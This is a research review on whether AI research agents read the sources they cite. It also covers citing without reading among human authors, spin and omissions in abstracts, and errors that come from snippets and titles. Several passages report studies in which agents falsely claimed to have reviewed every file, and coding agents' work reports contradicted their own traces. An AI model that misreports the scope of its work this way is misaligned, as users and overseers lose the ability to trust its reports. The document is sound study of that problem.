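No one appears to have directly counted the research reports that present an inference about a paper as something the agent read. Doing so would require an auditor to establish what text the agent received from each paper, whether the claim went beyond that text, and whether the report disclosed it when it did.

An opening rate covers only part of the first step. Suppose an agent cites 100 papers and opens 19. If it accurately restates a snippet for each of the other 81 and labels every one, it has presented no inference as reading. But it might instead invent a finding for all 81, and also for the 19 it opened if it skimmed them or received only their abstracts. With an opening rate of 19%, the agent could therefore have presented anywhere from 0 to 100 inferences as reading.

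Checking citations afterwards also doesn't show whether an agent opened the papers it cited. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited search and research products by downloading the pages they listed and asking a language model whether each page supported each statement. Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. Like other checks that don't use the trace, this audit would count a citation as accurate even if the agent had correctly guessed what the page said without opening it.

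The closest available evidence comes from agents that review files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five tasks, including checking a collection of mathematical proofs and auditing the code of a billing service. The files for each task fitted within every model's context window, so every agent had room to read them all. Each agent was told to report how it had scoped its review.

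Smyth and colleagues compared the agents' reports with their traces. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it.

Three of the models also appear in the table of opening rates. Luna disclosed the omission in 3 of its 78 incomplete reviews, Sol in 3 of 59, and Sonnet 5 in 13 of 75. So, at least on tasks like these, these models seldom disclose that they skipped material a user asked them to read.

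These gaps led agents to miss defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, but 1.8% when they hadn't. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while those that had touched every file missed 32.4%. A user who believed the false claim would have had no reason to look for the missed defects.

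In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, which are further copies of a model that handle part of the task. More of these runs touched every file, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still did not disclose the gap.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the final answer can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim to have finished. Admitting that the work is unfinished might even score lower. They didn't test this explanation. They note that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

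The 52.8% figure shouldn't be applied to research reports. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding, partly because agents didn't reliably show the behaviour on simpler collections of files. The user had also asked for a review of particular files, so "I reviewed all the files" was a natural thing for an agent to write. A research agent usually chooses its own sources, and nobody asks it to list the ones it read. Research agents might therefore make fewer false claims about what they read, but perhaps almost never state whether they opened a source.

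*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in ordinary programming work. It compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it established. In a separate sample of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. Others misreported what the agent had observed or cited irrelevant evidence. Citing irrelevant evidence is probably the closest of these to citing an unread paper, but the reports were about code, and the two problems may not be equally common.

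### How often people cite without reading

Human authors also cite papers they haven't read. The best-known estimate of how often they do this, from Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!*, is based on misprints in references. Two authors who look up the same paper are unlikely to make the same typing error in its page number, so if many references contain the same error, most were probably copied from someone else's bibliography.

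They looked at about 4,300 citations of one famous physics paper. Of these, 196 contained misprints, but there were only 45 different misprints. At least 151 authors had therefore repeated an error that someone else had made. If everyone who made a new error had read the paper, and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers would be

R = D/T = 45/196 ≈ 23%,

where D is the number of distinct misprints and T is the total number of misprinted citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury treated this as an upper limit, because some of the 45 may have copied a correct reference and mistyped it. They put the share of readers at about 20%.

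*An introduction to the theory of citing* replaces the assumption that everyone who made a new error had read the paper with the assumption that readers and non-readers are equally likely to introduce one. The ratio stays the same, provided that people copy correct references as often as incorrect ones. The 45 misprints led to 151 copies, an average of about 3.4 each. If each reference taken from the paper itself also led to 3.4 copies, the originals would make up 1/(1 + 3.4) of the total, or 23% again.

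Critics objected to the inference that someone who copied a reference had not read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, calls this a fallacy because a scientist can read a paper carefully and then copy the reference from another bibliography to save time. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, made the same point and added that one would have to check the citing papers themselves to establish that an author had copied an error. Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so anyone who had the paper to hand gained little by copying.

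Others questioned the size of the estimate more than the idea behind it. Stegmann (2002), in a message titled *Read before you cite!*, accepted that authors often cite papers they haven't read, but thought some of the equations needed changing. According to the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003), a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 20% might be too low and suggested 50%. The method provides fairly convincing evidence that authors copy references, but much weaker evidence of how many of them hadn't read the paper.

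Copied mistakes in content are stronger evidence that a source went unchecked. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, which two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the same passage, and six repeated all three mistakes. Their authors may have read Ortega at some point, but they can hardly have checked the quotation against the book. Seven papers are too few to estimate how often this happens.

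*GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation errors since the arrival of language models, surveyed researchers and found that 13 of 75 respondents (17.3%) admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. With so few respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 27% from sampling error alone, and some people may not have wanted to admit it. In the same survey, 39 of 94 authors said they pasted in ready-formatted references without checking them.

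None of these figures gives a fair comparison with agents. Luna's 19% on ResearcherBench happens to be close to Simkin and Roychowdhury's 20%, but they estimated what share of the people who cited one famous paper had ever read it. Luna's figure is the share of links, to all kinds of documents, that it opened while writing one set of reports. A physicist may have read a paper years before citing it, and an agent may have encountered one in training, but the agent has no reliable way to tell what it remembers from what it is guessing.

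People rarely say how much of a paper they had access to either, though some do. In *Retrievable but Unencountered*, a review of research on how readers find library ebooks, Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026) sorted every source they retrieved into three groups: full text, abstract and metadata only, or mentioned in another source. If they had only an abstract, they would report only what it stated and tell the reader that they had nothing more. They would not use a result they knew only from another paper's summary.

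This is stricter than the usual practice in reviews, and an agent could follow the same rules. But Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias don't publish the classification of each source. In a table, they identify four studies that they read in full, but they don't label the 34 entries in the reference list, and they never attribute a finding to an abstract. A reader can't tell whether they had the full text of everything they relied on or left out some of the labels.

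## What do abstracts leave out or misstate?

An agent that has only a paper's abstract can limit its report to what the abstract contains, as Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias did, but the report will still repeat any errors in the abstract.

An abstract can omit something important in the paper, such as how many people stopped taking a drug, or misstate something by making a claim that the paper contradicts or doesn't justify. When the abstract omits a point, an agent can either say that the abstract doesn't cover it or guess. The agent can do much less about a misstatement, because it usually looks like any other sentence. If the agent repeats it accurately, the resulting claim is grounded in the abstract but unsupported by the paper.

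### How often abstracts and papers disagree

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) covers 14 surveys and three systematic reviews of biomedical abstracts. The share of abstracts that were inconsistent with the full paper ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%.

That median isn't very informative because it mixes two kinds of abstract. Six of the studies compared a journal article's abstract with the article itself, and the other 11 compared conference abstracts with papers published later. The six journal studies also differed in what they counted as a fault.

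| Field and year of study | Articles | What counted as a fault | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, 1999 | 264 | Data that differed from the article or were absent from it | 18% to 68%, depending on the journal |
| Psychology, 2002 | 400 | Information or claims that conflicted with the article or were absent from it | 8% to 18%, depending on the journal; 13% overall |
| Pharmacy, 2004 | 243 | As above, plus breaches of the journal's instructions and differences in where information appeared | 61% |
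| Trials with a non-significant main result, 2010 | 72 | Wording that made the result look favourable | 58%, in the conclusions |
| Accuracy of diagnostic tests, 2013 | 126 | Giving only the best results, or drawing stronger conclusions than the article | 23% |
| Spinal surgery, 2014 | 40 | Data that differed from the article or were absent from it, or missing negative results | 75% |

The 8% to 18% reported for psychology abstracts is a rate of misstatement. The researchers called it an "omission" when the abstract contained something that the article lacked, which is the reverse of what the word means here. A psychology abstract could therefore leave out every failed test and still pass, so the share that lacked something important could be much higher. The same limitation applies to the general medicine study.

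The pharmacy figure has the opposite problem, since it includes some faults that would hardly mislead anyone. But more serious faults were still common. A quarter of the abstracts contained numbers that differed from the article's, and a quarter contained data missing from the article.

### Conference abstracts

Researchers often submit a conference abstract before they have finished the study, so the later paper may have more participants, a different analysis or a different answer. *Discrepancies between Abstracts Presented at International Association for Dental Research Annual Sessions* (Prasad, Lee and colleagues, 2012) compared 114 conference abstracts with the papers that followed and found at least one major difference in 65% of the pairs. The results had changed in 48% and the conclusions in 39%. The sample had grown in 30 pairs and shrunk in 13.

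In the conference studies in Li and colleagues' review, some details differed between abstract and paper much more often than others. In paediatrics, 59% of abstracts gave a different sample size from the paper, but only 5% came to a different conclusion about whether the treatment worked. In cancer research, 78% gave a different number of participants analysed, the top of the review's range. In food safety, the direction of the effect differed in 14%. Four of the studies separated major from minor differences, and between 5% and 45% of their abstracts had major ones.

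Many of these rates are high, but none of the 17 studies measured both kinds of abstract by the same rules, so the review can't show how much less reliable conference abstracts are. When a result changes between the conference and the paper, the abstract may still have been right about the data available at the time, but an agent shouldn't cite it for the study's final result.

Sometimes the agent can cite only the abstract because no full paper was published. Of the 371 abstracts that Prasad and colleagues examined, only 128 had led to a published paper within five years.

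### Methods

*Are Abstracts Enough for Hypothesis Generation?* (Sybrandt, Carrabba and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 104 genetics articles in which the full text contained up to four times as many relevant keywords as the abstract, although the abstract had the highest density of them. Abstracts are denser partly because they leave out the methods.

An abstract usually makes clear what kind of study the researchers did. In the two conference comparisons that checked this, the design given in the abstract matched the one in the paper in 95% and 99% of cases. Abstracts are much less likely to explain how the researchers carried out the study. *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts*, which covers trials in ten nursing journals, found details of randomisation in less than a third of the abstracts published since 2009. Without those details, an agent can't judge whether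 a trial described as randomised was randomised properly.

Conference abstracts leave out even more. In urology, 70% didn't identify a main outcome, so readers couldn't tell whether the reported result was the one the trial was designed to measure. In orthopaedics, only 8% reported the same statistical methods as the paper.

### Caveats

Authors tend to state the finding in the abstract but leave its qualifications in the body. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) gives an example from a paper on histoplasmosis, a fungal infection. In the body, the histoplasmosis researchers concluded that their test "appears to be a useful method" and that patients with the lung form needed more study. In the abstract, they called it "an objective test for histoplasmosis" and didn't ask for more research.

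Estimates of how often abstracts overstate a paper's results depend on the field and on how strict the reviewers are. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* (Velde, van Heteren et al., 2021) found a stronger conclusion in the abstract than in the full text in 13% of trials. In psychiatry, about a third of the abstracts that claimed a treatment was effective exaggerated the results reported in the full text, according to earlier work cited in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki et al., 2019).

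Abstracts often omit the caveat that a study can't establish cause and effect. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) found causal language in 53% of 128 abstracts. In one, the authors wrote that a drug "increases" oxygen pressure in the brain, based on measurements before and after treatment in seven patients. An agent that repeated this would quote the abstract accurately but pass on a claim the study couldn't support. If the abstract also describes the study design, the agent should check whether that design can support the causal verb before copying it.

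### Effect sizes

Some trial abstracts don't give a number for the main result. Bernal-Delgado and Fisher (2008), in *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm*, reviewed a random sample of 363 trials from leading medical journals in 2003. A quarter of the abstracts gave no figure for the treatment's effect on the main outcome.

Some abstracts call a benefit "significant" without giving a P value or a confidence interval. *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration* found this in the results sections of 31% of abstracts from 96 trials of treatments for the eye disease. "Significant" means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and in a large trial even a tiny difference can be significant. An agent that changes "significantly reduced" to "substantially reduced" therefore makes a claim about size that the original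 word doesn't support.

*Dependability of results in conference abstracts of randomized controlled trials in ophthalmology* found that more than half of the abstracts studied didn't report whether the main result was statistically significant.

### Harms

Bernal-Delgado and Fisher found that 243 of their 363 articles reported some harm from the treatment, but only 130 of those (53.5%) mentioned harm in the abstract. Abstracts mentioned harm more often when it was statistically significant (41 of 54 articles). Those that mentioned harm usually gave no numbers, only a general statement that there were no differences in adverse events.

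Of the 228 abstracts in the sample that didn't mention harm, 113 summarised articles that did report it. An agent can therefore infer almost nothing about a treatment's safety from such an abstract. If it had written "the trial reported no side effects" for each one, it would have been wrong about half the time.

How often abstracts report harms varies widely between sets of trials. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* collects earlier reviews that checked trials against a reporting guideline. Six of those reviews give a figure for the title and abstract, and the share of trials that met the guideline's requirement on harms ranged from 12% to 88%. Lazarus and colleagues found that 27% of their 128 abstracts left out adverse events or played down harm.

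Sometimes the full paper doesn't report harms either. A third of the articles Bernal-Delgado and Fisher studied didn't mention harm anywhere. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the current standard for reporting trials, cites a review of 133 articles in general medical journals. Of these, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events and 48% gave none on people who withdrew because of side effects.

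### Negative results

A trial usually measures several outcomes, and the abstract has room for only some of them. *"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) looked at 43 trials with no clearly stated main outcome, where the authors could choose which results to put forward. The main text included at least one non-significant result in 32 of the trials (74%), but the abstract did so in only 12 (28%).

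One missing result may not matter much to a reader who wants to know whether a dressing has any promise, but it matters more when an agent combines 20 such abstracts into a review of wound care. The agent would see mostly successes and could describe the evidence as consistent. It couldn't tell from the abstracts that the trials also produced many null results.

### Spin

Authors can also report a negative result in a way that makes it look positive. Researchers call this spin, whether or not the authors intend to deceive.

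*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), by Yun, Zhang and colleagues, reprints an example from a breast cancer trial of 400 patients. The main outcome was the time before the disease progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of progression under the new treatment with the rate under the older one, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. So the new treatment might have cut the rate by about a quarter or raised it by 14%. The trial's investigators concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the older one. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that two treatments are equally good, and the interval leaves room for the new one to be somewhat worse.

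Boutron, Dutton and colleagues made the first systematic count in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). They examined 616 trial reports published in one month and selected the 72 with a non-significant main outcome.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Results in the abstract | 38% |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 58% |
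| Results in the main text | 29% |
| Discussion in the main text | 43% |
| Conclusions in the main text | 50% |

Chiu and colleagues later reviewed 35 reports on spin. For trials of this type, the median rate of spin was 60.5% in abstracts and 60.3% in main texts. An agent can't avoid spin just by opening the paper, because the discussion usually has the same slant as the abstract. The full paper also gives the agent the tables, but they help only if the agent uses them instead of copying the conclusion.

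Severe spin may still be more common in abstracts than in main texts. In 30% of 474 abstracts, the conclusions had a high level of spin, for instance because they expressed no uncertainty or recommended the treatment without acknowledging that the main result was non-significant. The same was true of 22% of 346 main texts. The two groups don't cover all the same trials, so the difference is only suggestive.

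Judging spin involves interpretation, and counts differ a lot even within a field. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found it in 57% of 93 abstracts, while *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* found it in 27% of 66 in cardiology. Both percentages cover only trials that didn't get the result the researchers were looking for. Quoting any single percentage as the rate for medicine would be a mistake.

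A research agent probably couldn't tell which papers are likely to contain spin by checking who funded them. Chiu and colleagues combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found that industry-funded studies were about as likely to contain spin as the rest (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). A non-significant main outcome was the only factor that several studies linked to spin, and the agent can look for that in the abstract.

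### Does spin change what readers think?

Spin in an abstract does affect how doctors judge a treatment, although the effect seems to be modest. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) rewrote cancer abstracts to remove the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either the original or the rewritten version. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35.

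Some readers may be able to resist spin when the abstract gives them the evidence against it. Tsujimoto and colleagues analysed a trial in which 567 Japanese doctors read abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. Where an abstract hadn't properly reported the main outcome, the investigators added it so that an attentive reader could notice if the conclusion was overstated. Of the doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 44% still rated its validity at 5 or more out of 10, compared with about 57% of those who read an accurate one.

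Doctors who had led research were better at spotting overstatement. They also rated accurate conclusions lower, which suggests that they were partly more sceptical of everything. An agent whose developers tell it to distrust abstracts could likewise doubt accurate ones.

Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But spin still swayed the models. When they rated how beneficial the treatment was, every model, including those that were good at detecting spin, showed a bigger gap between the spun and rewritten versions than the clinicians had.

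The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts as summaries for the public. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and their average scores were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had been spun. This is probably the most relevant result for a research agent, since summarising abstracts is a large part of its work.

The comparison with clinicians is only rough, because each clinician read one abstract while the models rated both versions of all 30, and models may use more of a ten-point scale than people do. The two versions also differed in content as well as tone. In the breast cancer example, the rewritten abstract added death rates and dropped a measure that favoured the new treatment. Its conclusion that the treatment "was not more effective" arguably overstates the case against the treatment, because the trial had only failed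 to show that it was more effective. The models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so newer ones may do better.

Yun and colleagues also found that prompts could reduce the effect. One approach they tested was telling the model whether the abstract contained spin. An agent could similarly check an abstract for spin before using its conclusion, though it wouldn't do so automatically.

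### What reporting guidelines have achieved

In 2008 the CONSORT group, which sets standards for reporting trials, published a checklist for abstracts. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008) explain in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* that space limits force authors to leave things out, and warn that omitting side effects and other contrary results could seriously mislead readers.

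Abstracts have become slightly more complete since then. In the ten nursing journals, the average abstract gained 1.75 points on the checklist after 2009. Authors became more likely to give the trial's registration and its results for the main outcome, but they still reported harms poorly. Studies of heart failure, cancer and Covid-19 trials found similar improvements over time, although a rise after 2009 doesn't prove that the checklist caused it. Li and colleagues mention a trial in which authors received instructions on keeping the data in their abstracts accurate, but the instructions didn't help.

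A checklist is in any case better suited to omissions than to spin. An abstract can include every required item and still present a null result as encouraging. Recent counts suggest that authors still do this often:

- *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found spin in 78% of 51 abstracts.
- *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (2025) found it in the title or abstract of 53% of 66 allergy and immunology trials.
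- *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 35% of 71 trial reports, counting more than the abstracts.

These come from different fields and different reviewers, so they don't show whether spin has become more or less common since 2010.

### Outside medicine

Nearly all of these figures come from medical research, though a few cover psychology. Besides the study of 400 articles, *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* cites a count that found spin in 56% of 116 psychology and psychiatry trials. That is close to the medical rates, but trials are only a small part of psychology and an even smaller part of social science.

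The medical rates don't apply directly to machine learning. The usual measure of spin needs a trial with a stated main outcome and a test of significance. Many machine learning papers have neither, and instead compare a new method with older ones on several benchmarks. An abstract that named only the benchmarks where the new method won would have much the same kind of spin as the wound care abstracts, but the wound care figures don't show how common that is in machine learning.

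*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the problem that a citing agent faces. It uses a database about the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*. The database's curators write short statements about genes and cite a paper for each. Wang and colleagues asked whether the cited paper's abstract was enough to support the statement. They had the paper's full text for 1,642 pairs of statement and paper.

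| What the abstract supported | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The detailed claim | 707 | 43% |
| Only its core | 585 | 36% |
| Not enough of it | 350 | 21% |

The shares are almost the same for the full set of 1,857 pairs, which includes papers without an accessible PDF.

The language model Llama 3.3 assigned these labels using one fixed prompt, and Wang and colleagues caution that they aren't expert judgements. A search experiment gives some reason to trust them. When the search covered only abstracts, the cited paper appeared in the top 1,000 results for 99% of the claims with full support and 78% of those with insufficient support. When the search also covered the body of the papers, the figure for claims with insufficient support rose to 97%, as expected if the missing evidence was usually in the body. Still, some of the 350 may be poor citations, or statements that lost their context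 when the researchers extracted them from the database.

The curators were also looking for precise facts. One of their statements is that the activity of the gene *pkaC*, measured by its messenger RNA, starts low and peaks 20 hours into development, but the cited abstract describes the study only in general terms. A report that needed only each paper's main finding would find it missing from the abstract less than 57% of the time.

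The 585 pairs in the middle row are probably the riskiest for an agent. Because the abstract confirms the core of the claim, the agent may treat it as a sufficient source and add the hour, the dose or the direction from what it knows about similar genes, and nothing in the abstract would contradict those details. When the abstract clearly falls short, a careful agent has an obvious reason to open the paper or drop the claim.

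## What goes wrong when the evidence is only a snippet or a title?

An abstract is at least meant to summarise the whole paper, whereas a search engine picks a snippet to fit the query. What the snippet leaves out therefore depends partly on how the agent worded its search.

### How snippets mislead

Search Engine Journal describes a test by Sarah Presch, a director at Dragon Metrics. When Presch searched Google for "link between coffee and hypertension", the top of the page showed a passage saying that caffeine can cause spikes in blood pressure. Searching for "no link between coffee and hypertension" brought up a passage from the same Mayo Clinic article saying that caffeine has no long-term effect. Both statements could be true, since caffeine might raise blood pressure briefly without a lasting effect. But an agent that searches for the answer it expects might see only the passage that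 supports it. These were Featured Snippets, which Google highlights as direct answers, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary results.

A snippet can also leave out words that change the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a paper on the invented drug trelozine contains the sentence "We found no evidence that trelozine reduced migraine in adolescents." If the snippet starts after the fifth word, it reads "trelozine reduced migraine in adolescents". A snippet that ends too early can lose a condition, so that "in adults who had not responded to other drugs" becomes "in adults…".

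No one appears to have counted how often search engine snippets of research papers leave out necessary context. The closest figures come from Hirsch and colleagues, who had a language model judge whether full web pages supported the whole of each passage that two research systems had extracted from them. Extraction had removed necessary context from 3.8% of 189 passages from AI-Q and 6.4% of 110 from MS-Agent, or about seven passages in each. Search engine snippets may lose necessary context more or less often than these passages did.

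The agent's answer may give no sign that something is missing. *SELD* (2026) studied what models lose when software shortens their input. It compared the effect of deleting a key sentence from a text with that of deleting another sentence of the same length. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the model's answer.

Short passages aren't necessarily bad evidence, though. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) compared ways of giving a model text from the web. Passages selected from the pages themselves beat search-engine snippets at every length tested. They also beat whole pages by 3.5 to 8.2 percentage points at lengths from 256 to 6,144 tokens, because whole pages used up space on unrelated text. The agent in *CORE* (2026) also received short passages, but it could request the surrounding text. It answered three sets of questions more accurately than two other research agents.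 These questions had known answers, so the results may not carry over to long reports.

Snippets also help an agent decide what to read. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), an agent saw a 25-token snippet for each section of a document before choosing which sections to open. Removing the snippets lowered its accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points. Using a snippet to choose what to read is much safer than citing it. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search products choose their citations, instructs the model not to cite a snippet unless it has also received the page's content.

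### Outdated answers in *Retrieved but Not Read*

Sometimes the snippet is accurate but the page is out of date. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. They are 62 changes to US drug labels, 52 financial facts, 47 athletes' transfers, 43 deaths, 13 facts from company filings (mostly about senior officers) and 8 reclassified chemicals, so none is a research paper's finding.

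The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's web search. Luna searched in all 1,747 episodes but opened no page in 53.6% of them. An episode is one prompt and everything the model does to answer it.

In one episode, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, in a prompt that gave the date as 8 August 2026. It ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, for Chriss's name and the words "CEO PayPal leadership". It got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on the company's site. Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

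The search probably made this mistake more likely, because it included the old CEO's name and covered only a site that keeps its old articles. Luna needed a newer page, so opening the cited article might not have helped unless Luna had noticed the date.

Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models the same ten saved search results for each of 223 facts. The ten always included a page with the current answer, because the researchers added one when the search hadn't found it. The share of episodes in which a model opened no pages ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Luna's share was 9.9%, compared with 53.6% when it used OpenAI's search, so how much the same model reads can vary greatly with its tools.

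| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers with a citation that the cited page contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 6.4% (62 of 962) |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.6% (11 of 683) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% (8 of 632) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

Skipping pages is associated with making mistakes, but these rates don't show how much of the difference comes from the skipping. The three configurations that most often opened nothing were also the least accurate at checking claims, and they may simply be weaker models. Luna opened far fewer pages with OpenAI's search than with the saved results, but it was right on slightly more of the plain questions (93.5% versus 91.8%).

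Outdated answers were also most common on questions about athletes' transfers, which account for at least 53 of the 87 in the top row. On those questions, the open-weight models gave an outdated answer 20.2% of the time when they opened no pages, compared with 2.1% (1 of 48) when they cited a page they had opened. This is partly because the athlete's new club appeared in the search snippets for 72% of transfers and the old club for 70%, so the model often had to choose between them.

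Drug labels are probably the closest of these topics to research papers, since the answer is usually deep inside a long document. The snippets contained the new wording for only 5 of the 62 label changes, so a model that read only the snippets would nearly always have had to guess or decline to answer.

When plain questions asked for sources, the cited page contradicted the model's answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 for current ones. A reader who followed the link would often have found the mistake, and the model could have found it the same way.

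### What happens when the model gets the page

Walters and colleagues also tested more directly whether having the page prevents errors. They asked three models whether 50 claims, each naming an athlete's former club, were accurate.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim when it had to search | Accepted it with the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
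| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures. This is much better evidence that seeing the page prevents errors than the pooled rates are, because it compares the same model on the same claims. But the researchers also chose the right page for the model. If Gemma had to choose, it might open an outdated page, so telling it to read more might not eliminate its errors.

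Even with the page in the prompt, qwen3-8b accepted 8 outdated claims. To see why a model might do this, Walters and colleagues measured how strongly three models favoured each club at successive layers. The prompts included a false statement that the athlete still played for the old club, along with the current Wikipedia page. The page influenced qwen3-8b even when it got the answer wrong. In those cases, the new club typically ranked above the old one at first in the upper layers, but fell below it in the last few.

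Reminding the model of the question helped somewhat. In another task, where models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the full prompt after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failed attempts.

The 6.4% is not an estimate of how often agents misreport papers from snippets. A trial's result doesn't change the way an athlete's club does, and most of these questions had a one-line answer. Luna was the only commercial model tested, and it is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models. But it may make more mistakes in ordinary prose, because most prompts required a fixed answer line with "cannot verify" as an option. Adding that line lowered Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points when it answered from memory. Agents are probably most likely to misreport a paper when its finding contradicts what the model learned in training.

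### What a title can tell an agent

A title may state a conclusion, ask a question or only name a topic. Bernal-Delgado and Fisher's *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* states its main finding but doesn't give the frequency. Sybrandt and colleagues' *Are Abstracts Enough for Hypothesis Generation?* doesn't give the answer. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* doesn't indicate whether the reporting was good or bad.

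A title that states a conclusion can still mislead. Zyskind's *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) sounds like a paper about models that can't recognise new research. But when Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra for a yes or no, it correctly judged that 98% of 40 new research questions hadn't been studied. The problem was in its ordinary answers, only 8% of which said so plainly. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues also found that some titles contain spin.

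When a title only names a topic, an agent may assume that the paper did exactly what the user is asking about. *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers, gives an example in which the request required deep learning. A language model rated the paper *Visual Discovery at Pinterest* a full match based on its title and abstract, apparently because visual search and object detection usually involve deep learning. Human reviewers rated it a partial match because the text didn't mention deep learning.

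Even with abstracts, models can overestimate what a paper covers. Zyskind gave six models the same lists of titles, years and abstracts and asked whether researchers had already studied certain questions. In 38 cases, a model described a paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one important way. Astra checked those descriptions separately and found that 26 were wrong. When the models later checked the papers themselves, mostly with the full text, they rejected 21 of the 26. They had more text the second time but also a narrower task, so it's unclear how much the full text helped.

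### Titles cited from memory

An agent can also cite a title from memory, which may be inaccurate, rather than from a search. Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, measured this while testing an agent that looks up the magnetic order of materials (the pattern formed by their magnetic moments). They asked Claude Sonnet 5 about 18 materials, six times each, with no access to papers, and it usually cited papers by title alone.

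Sun and Peng found that for 25% of the magnetic orders with a citation they could check (95% interval 14% to 39%), none of the cited titles led to a paper in the literature databases. Some of these titles may belong to real papers that the databases don't include. Sun and Peng also left out 42 citations whose titles resembled a real paper's but didn't clearly match it.

Many of the other citations were to real papers that didn't support the claim. The abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of the 122 citations to papers with an abstract (17%, interval 9% to 26%). The rate was 5% when the model had abstracts from a single search and 7% when it could search repeatedly and read papers. Checking only that the cited papers existed would not have caught any of the 21.

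The exact rate is uncertain because a language model judged whether each abstract supported the claim, and it was wrong on 8 of 31 difficult cases that the researchers labelled by hand. It also had only the abstracts, so it would have missed any contradiction found only in the body of a paper.

The model's errors could be hard to spot. For the compound FePS₃, it named the right kind of magnetic order in all six answers but gave the wrong vector, the set of numbers describing how the pattern repeats. Its stated confidence on FePS₃ and a related compound ranged from 55 to 90 out of 100.

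The 25% and 17% apply only to Sonnet 5, and newer models may do better. On Sun and Peng's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and includes citation quality, Claude Opus 5.5 got 0.805 from memory and Sonnet 5 got 0.548.

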